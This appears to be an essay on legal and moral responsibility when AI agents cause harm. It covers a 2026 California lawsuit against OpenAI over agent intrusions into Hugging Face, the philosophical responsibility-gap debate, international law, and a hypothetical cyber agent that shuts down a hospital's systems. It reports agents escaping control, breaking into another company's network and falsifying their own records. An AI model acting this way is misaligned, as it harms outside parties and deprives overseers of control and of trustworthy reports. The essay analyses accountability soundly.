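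OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesman said it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The point about disclosure is fair, because prosecutors drew on OpenAI's own reports and might have had less to use against a more secretive company. But other companies' breaches don't affect whether OpenAI should have resumed its tests on 7 July. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

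California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, about half the value of the free computing that the outside investigators used. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. Such an order could matter more than the money, because a court could enforce it and OpenAI could not end it on its own.

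Hugging Face has not publicly claimed compensation. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in July that he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. As of December 2026, no fine, award of damages or criminal charge was publicly known for any of these intrusions, including the 2025 espionage campaign. It is too early to conclude that none will follow, since the Japanese court convicted the six JCO employees three and a half years after the Tokaimura accident.

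## Who is responsible when no one chose the harm

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a court cannot put the agents on trial. Some philosophers think such cases can leave nobody to hold responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. Their argument is more than twenty years old, and it applies both to software that misplaces a container of plutonium and to an uncontrolled agent in a foreign network. If it is sound, a government could avoid blame for an AI system's worst acts by giving the system more freedom.

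### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. The maker of a machine transfers control of it to the user by explaining in the operating manual what the machine will do.

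Learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn traffic patterns by trial and error, and they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer installed a sound learning algorithm but could not have predicted this delay, because the lifts have since changed their own settings. Nobody in the building gave a bad command either. Making errors is part of how the lifts learn, so the delay is not a defect.

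In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers it has identified as surrendering, and asked whether to blame its programmers, the commanding officer or the aircraft. The programmers may have warned the buyer of the danger, and a system that learns can make choices they did not encourage. The officer did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes little sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, partly because the relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He therefore concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

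The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
2. Nobody could foresee or control some of the things a learning system does.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for those things.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Matthias mostly discussed moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the first premise look stronger than it is. The law often holds people responsible for harm without proof that they could have prevented it.

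### Responsibility without personal fault

States are the clearest example. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as existing law. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its obligations if the conduct is attributable to it, which in this context means that the law treats the conduct as the state's own. There is no general requirement that anybody meant harm or was careless, although a particular obligation may include one. Four articles matter most here:

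- **State organs (Article 4).** Whatever an army, ministry or intelligence agency does in its official role is the state's conduct.
- **Authorised private bodies (Article 5).** A company that exercises government powers under the state's law, such as a firm running a prison, acts for the state while it uses those powers.
- **Acts beyond instructions (Article 7).** The state remains responsible when its organs or authorised bodies exceed their authority or disobey orders.
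- **Private actors under state control (Article 8).** A private group's conduct is the state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

An AI agent is none of these. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, treats autonomous cyber software as a tool, not a separate legal entity, because people choose its overall goal and exercise control before they activate it. The relevant conduct is therefore the military unit's use of the agent. Marques, a legal researcher, argues from Article 7 that AI creates no legal vacuum. If a state is responsible for the acts of soldiers who disobey orders, it can hardly deny responsibility for an operation because its software behaved unexpectedly.

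A state can more easily avoid responsibility when it works through a private group. In 1986, the International Court of Justice declined to treat abuses by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, as American acts. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but the court lacked proof that it had "effective control" over the operations in which the abuses took place. A government that gave a criminal gang an AI agent and general encouragement might avoid responsibility under the same rule. Article 7 does not cover such groups, so lawyers would have to argue whether the agent's excesses were incidental to the job the state had given the gang or clearly outside it.

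Strict liability goes further, because it can require payment without any fault. It applies to nuclear plant operators and, in one field, to states. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground, but no similar treaty covers malware. In January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered debris from its nuclear reactor across northern Canada. The convention did not require Canada to prove that a Soviet engineer had been careless. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

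These rules show that the first premise is false as a claim about who must explain or pay, but it is still plausible as a claim about blame. Matthias himself recognised this difference. He wrote that if a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician on Earth, and society as a whole bears the cost. Similarly, compensation could pay for a hospital's new computers, but a dead patient's family would still not know who had taken the risk.

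### Releasing something unpredictable

The second premise depends on what a person has to foresee. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can control a risk without controlling what the machine does. By his definition, a person controls an outcome if it would happen in every relevantly similar situation where she gave the order and in none where she did not.

Suppose a commander releases an AI agent and it disables a particular hospital's computers. She did not control that outcome, because in many similar situations the agent would not have disabled them. But she did control whether there was a risk that some computers, possibly including a hospital's, would fail. Her order created that risk, and she can be responsible for it.

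Sparrow accepted part of this. He wrote that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that its behaviour is hard to predict, using it may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He thought the comparison failed once a machine really chose its own targets. Holding its programmers responsible would then be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

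Today's agents are closer to the artillery than to the grown-up child. They can pursue a goal in ways that nobody wanted, as OpenAI's did, but the goal came from their instructions and training. The artillery comparison is also imperfect, because gunners have tables showing how far shells usually stray, and no such table exists for an agent in an unfamiliar network. This makes the risk harder to estimate, but it does little to excuse whoever deploys the agent.

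The law distinguishes several ways of being at fault for a risk, and each requires different proof.

| Standard | What somebody must prove | Where proof may fail with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intention or knowledge | The person meant to cause the harm, or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events | A small chance of harm is not knowledge that it will happen |
| Recklessness | She was aware of a serious and unjustified risk and took it anyway | The warning may have stayed with the engineers |
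| Negligence | A reasonable person in her position would have seen the risk and acted on it | Nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable |
| Command responsibility | She knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them | A machine's mistake is not a crime |

The International Criminal Court normally requires intention and knowledge, so it would be unable to convict anyone for most accidents with AI agents. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, by contrast, held in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. National courts can also convict people of negligence, as a Japanese court did after the Tokaimura accident.

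American judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it would lower the chance of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost $20,000 to find out which civilian services depend on a military server. The check would cut the chance of disabling a hospital from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000, and such an accident would cost $10 million. Then P × L is 0.004 × $10 million, or $40,000, and a force that skips the check is negligent. (The law of war puts it differently. It requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, without pricing a patient's life.)

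When an AI agent causes harm, it is difficult to identify who is responsible. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop of legal and technical experts, who thought that even a commander acting in good faith might struggle to judge whether it was reasonable to rely on an AI cyber tool. The commander could ask an engineer who monitors the tool, but the available tests often cannot settle the question. The participants also noted that a fast operation leaves less time for precautions, so it may sometimes be reasonable to act on an AI system's output without checking it.

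Haataja is more optimistic about planned attacks, because the people planning them can generally foresee the effects and design the software to stay within the law. He worries more about defensive tools that automatically strike back at an attacker, which would have to make complicated legal and factual judgments by themselves. His view of planned attacks fits software with fixed code and one known target well, but the workshop was concerned with malware that rewrites itself, whose effects are much harder to foresee. A commander who released such malware could not defend herself merely by saying that nobody knew how to test it, because the lack of a test was a reason not to release it.

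Command responsibility seems a natural doctrine to apply to a machine that resembles a disobedient soldier, and *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) proposes it as a model for defining meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch (2015) objected that a commander answers under this doctrine only for a subordinate's criminal act, and a robot cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires. The objection is correct, but it does not affect a commander's responsibility for her own decision to use the robot. The doctrine could also still apply to a general who looks on while an officer recklessly releases an AI agent, because the officer is a human subordinate who may well have committed a crime.

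This still leaves accidents that happen although everyone took reasonable care. The philosophers Simpson and Müller compare them to the collapse of a well-built bridge. People accept that such a collapse may be nobody's fault if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) agree that some such gaps in responsibility are acceptable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is still disputed.

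Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. That is hard to accept for a cyber attack, because the attacker chooses to run the risk and foreigners bear it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that the burden of using force must stay with the people who decide to use it. He adds that people can also be culpable for refusing to use AI if it could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. An officer who rejected an AI agent for fear of being blamed, and ordered an air raid instead, would be no less culpable than one who used the agent.

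### Could the machine answer for itself?

The third premise is the most secure. Holding someone morally responsible partly means thinking that blame or punishment would be appropriate, and Sparrow could not see what punishing a machine would involve. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Engineers can retrain or delete an agent, but they would do the same to a faulty program that nobody blames.

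The law can grant personhood to things that feel nothing, such as companies, which can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but the idea did not become law.

An electronic person could compensate a victim only with money that somebody had given it. If a contractor set up its cyber agent as a legal person with $100,000 and the agent caused $5 million of damage, the victim would recover 2% of the loss, and the contractor might owe nothing more. A company could cause the same problem, but people run companies, and they can testify, lose their jobs or go to prison. Personhood for an agent would protect its makers unless the law also made them liable for its debts.

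### One gap, several gaps or none

Some philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that people can adapt to new kinds of machine. Kiener (2025) thinks there is an abundance of responsibility for harm from AI, because many people are responsible for it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, think the debate rests on an older disagreement about how far responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment and blame.

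Kiener's view fits the cyber cases well, but having many people responsible may be little help to a victim. The designer can blame the user, the user can cite the tests, and the tester can cite the contract. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this "problem of many hands" in 1980, more than two decades before Matthias's paper.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the argument for a gap mixes up several problems, so that a remedy for one leaves the others untouched. They distinguish four:

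- **Culpability.** Nobody had the intention, foresight or control that would justify blaming her.
- **Moral accountability.** The people involved cannot explain to one another why the system did what it did. An officer might be unable to tell a colleague why the agent chose one server over another.
- **Public accountability.** Officials cannot or will not explain their decisions to the public, for example because a private supplier keeps the workings of its software secret.
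- **Active responsibility.** People do not realise that preventing the harm is their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about culpability, but in nuclear materials handling and offensive cyber operations, the gaps in public accountability and active responsibility are probably more serious. Secrecy would hide a cyber operation from the public even if it used no AI, and the operators at Tokaimura did not know that they were responsible for preventing a chain reaction. Making AI models easier to explain would not fix either problem.

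### The person nearest the machine

Institutions anxious to avoid a gap in responsibility may make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

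One of her examples is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Many accounts focused on operator error, although a presidential commission also found serious faults in the training, procedures and control room design.

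In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers alert during long hours of monitoring. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but none of the many people who designed the system were held criminally responsible.

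The four questions about information, time, understanding and power help to distinguish an operator who is at fault from one who is merely convenient to blame. Vasquez could have answered "yes" to most of them if she had watched the road. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked crucial information, and an officer who approves forty actions a minute lacks time. Putting a human in the loop under those conditions does little to improve safety, but it means someone can be disciplined when harm occurs.

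### A hospital loses its computers

Suppose two states are at war, and one authorises an AI agent to disable a server that schedules the other's military supply convoys. The agent discovers that the server relies on a service in a commercial data centre, and shuts that service down. A hospital also relies on the service. Its staff lose access to patient records, its operating theatres close for three days, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another city.

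A developer supplied the underlying AI model, along with a written warning that it did not reliably recognise civilian systems. A contractor turned the model into a cyber agent and left the warning out of its summary of the tests. The colonel who signed the order had read that summary, which covered 300 successful tests, none of which included a medical network. A sergeant was watching the agent when an unfamiliar name appeared on her screen, and she had 20 seconds to press the stop button.

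| Who | Legal route | Fact to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | State responsibility for breaking the law of war | Its forces released the agent without taking feasible precautions | It denies involvement and keeps the evidence secret |
| Commander | Prosecution for recklessness or negligence | She knew, or should have found out, that the tests left out hospitals | The summary misled her, and her own state would have to prosecute |
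| Operator | Military discipline for neglect of duty | She could have recognised the danger and acted in 20 seconds | She probably could not |
| Developer | A claim for negligence or a defective product | The model was defective, or the warning was inadequate, and this caused the outage | It gave a clear warning |
| Contractor | A claim for negligence, or for breach of contract | It knew of the warning and left it out | Protections for government contractors, and a contract that only the government can enforce |

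**The state.** Investigators must first find out who released the agent, and the state will probably say nothing. If they succeed, legal attribution is simple because the colonel's unit belongs to the armed forces, which Article 4 covers. It makes no difference that the agent exceeded its orders.

The victim's government would still have to show a breach. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify their targets and spare civilians, and hospitals have special protection. But participants in the Lieber Institute workshop debated whether data is an "object" that the law of war protects. If the agent had only deleted the hospital's records, the attacking state might argue that the main targeting rules did not apply. In peacetime, the victim might claim a violation of sovereignty, but Britain has said since 2018 that international law contains no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations.

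The hospital cannot sue in the International Court of Justice, which hears only disputes between states that have accepted its authority, but its government could. In a 1949 case about mines off the coast of Albania, the court allowed more use of indirect evidence when another state controlled the place where the events happened. The conclusions drawn from that evidence still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

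National courts offer little more, because states are largely immune from being sued abroad. In 2017 an American appeals court ruled that Ethiopia was immune from a claim over spyware on a Maryland man's computer, because part of the wrong happened outside the United States. But in 2022 an English judge allowed a similar claim against Saudi Arabia to go ahead. If the attacker were the United States, the hospital could not use the American law that lets people sue the government for negligence, because that law excludes injuries suffered abroad.

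The colonel in command did not want to harm the hospital or know that she would, so a charge of intentionally attacking it should fail. Recklessness requires proof that she noticed what was missing from the tests. If she did not notice, a prosecutor could still argue that a competent officer would have asked about the gap. The contractor's omission only partly excuses her, because she could see from the summary which networks the tests had covered. The largest obstacle to prosecuting her is that the order and the test records are secret, and the government that holds them would have to prosecute an officer for an operation it does not admit to.

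The operator, a sergeant, had the power to stop the agent because her stop button worked. She lacked information and understanding, because she didn't recognize the name on the screen and nobody had told her about the agent's weakness. Twenty seconds gave her enough time to press the button but not to find out what the name referred to. If her orders were to stop the agent whenever she saw something unfamiliar, she should have to explain why she didn't. Otherwise, punishing her would make her a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over.

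A developer that discloses a limitation has a good defence, and Sparrow thought that responsibility then passes to whoever uses the system anyway. Claims for defective products do not require the developer to have been careless, and the European Union's new directive on product liability expressly covers software, including AI. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so where it applied, the dead patient's family might have a case and the hospital would not. In the United States, a supplier can also escape liability for a design that the government approved in reasonable detail, if it warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

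The developer would be in a weaker position if it had learned of the fault after delivery and kept quiet. The American rule that bars suppliers from altering or disabling AI systems without approval might have prevented the developer from correcting the fault itself, but the developer could still have told the customer.

The case against the contractor is the strongest against any private party, because somebody at the company had the warning and decided what to put in the summary. But the contractor's agreement is with the government, so the hospital cannot enforce it. The contractor might also claim the government's immunity. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, tried a version of this defence when WhatsApp sued it, and an American appeals court rejected it in 2021. In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay about $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge later reduced to about $4 million.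 But NSO's customers were foreign governments, and an American court may well give more protection to a company that works for the United States and stays within its instructions.

The contractor left out a warning, the colonel accepted weak evidence, and the state employed them both, so there is no responsibility gap here. But the hospital lacks a way to prove their responsibility. Suppose its lawyers must win on four points: who released the agent, that it caused the outage, that someone was careless, and that no immunity applies. If they have a 70% chance on each and the points are independent, they have a 24% chance of winning on all four.

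There would be a real gap in responsibility if the developer had found no weakness, the contractor had tested the agent on realistic hospital networks, the colonel had read everything, and the agent had still failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. No individual would then deserve blame. The state would still have chosen to attack with a tool that might fail, and could fairly be asked to pay for the damage. It is doubtful that the law of war would require payment, because a state that took all feasible precautions may have broken no rule.

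### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to make a named person responsible for each risk before the operation starts. That person signs a statement of what could go wrong and why the risk is acceptable. British military aviation works this way. In 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, and a public review found that responsibility for the aircraft's safety had been badly diluted. The armed forces now appoint "duty holders" who are personally accountable for the safety of the aircraft under them.

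A risk owner in a cyber unit would need the power to refuse an operation, and staff who could explain the tests to her. Without these, she would only be signing to take the blame if something went wrong. Naming her would help most with the gap in active responsibility, because the colonel, the contractor and the developer could no longer each assume that someone else was dealing with the risk to hospitals.

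Tamper-evident logs deal with the lack of proof. A computer can reduce any record to a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the record. In a chained log, the code for entry number n is

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), e(n))

where e(n) is the new entry, h(n − 1) is the code for the previous one and H is the method of calculation. Anyone who changes an old entry also changes every later code. A unit could send its latest code each hour to an inspector outside the chain of command. With suitable precautions, the code would reveal nothing about the operation, but if a court or a parliamentary committee later obtained the log, it could detect any alteration to the entries that the code covered.

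OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records, and a hash-chained log would have preserved the false entries. A separate program that the agent cannot tamper with must therefore do the recording. A government could still refuse to open the log.

Agent identification, such as a digital signature that leads back to a registered company, would help victims find out whose software had entered their systems. It is reasonable to require this for commercial agents and for tests, and it might have spared Hugging Face a week of not knowing who had attacked it. Criminals would ignore the rule, and governments would exempt covert operations because a signature would reveal who was behind them. A sealed identifier that only an oversight body could read might be a compromise, but it would help victims only if that body were willing to tell them.

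It may be easier to label the hospital. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem, a counterpart to the red cross on an ambulance, to mark the computers of medical and humanitarian organisations. An agent could check for the emblem before acting, and a commander whose agent ignored a clear emblem would find it much harder to claim that nobody could have known. But the emblem could also guide malicious attackers to hospitals, and it would not have protected this one unless the shared data centre had carried it too.

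A duty to report incidents has the most immediate value, because doctors could restore a service sooner if they knew what had happened to it. The American rules on military cyber operations require reports to Congress but not to victims. A state could at least pass a technical warning through a trusted intermediary without admitting responsibility. The deadline would matter a great deal, since three days is a long time for an operating theatre to stay closed. Reporting duties also need to protect the people who report, because fewer officers will look for mistakes if admitting one reliably ends an officer's career.

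Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault. Whoever is liable would also have a reason to test the agent properly, even when no particular test is required. Strict liability suits private companies best, because they have insurers and assets and usually cannot rely on secrecy for long. Congress could also require that any deposit a company forfeits under the American programme for private cyber operations go to the victims.

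Strict liability gives a state another reason not to admit that it caused an accident, because an admission would oblige it to pay. NotPetya's victims have already seen a government refuse to admit responsibility. The Cosmos 954 case was different because debris of known origin had landed in Canada. Voluntary payments avoid some of this difficulty. Congress has authorised the Defense Department to pay foreign civilians for harm from its operations without accepting legal liability, and officials could use a similar scheme for cyber operations, with an intermediary to deliver the money. The hospital could then restore its computers without going to court, though its staff might never learn who had disabled them.
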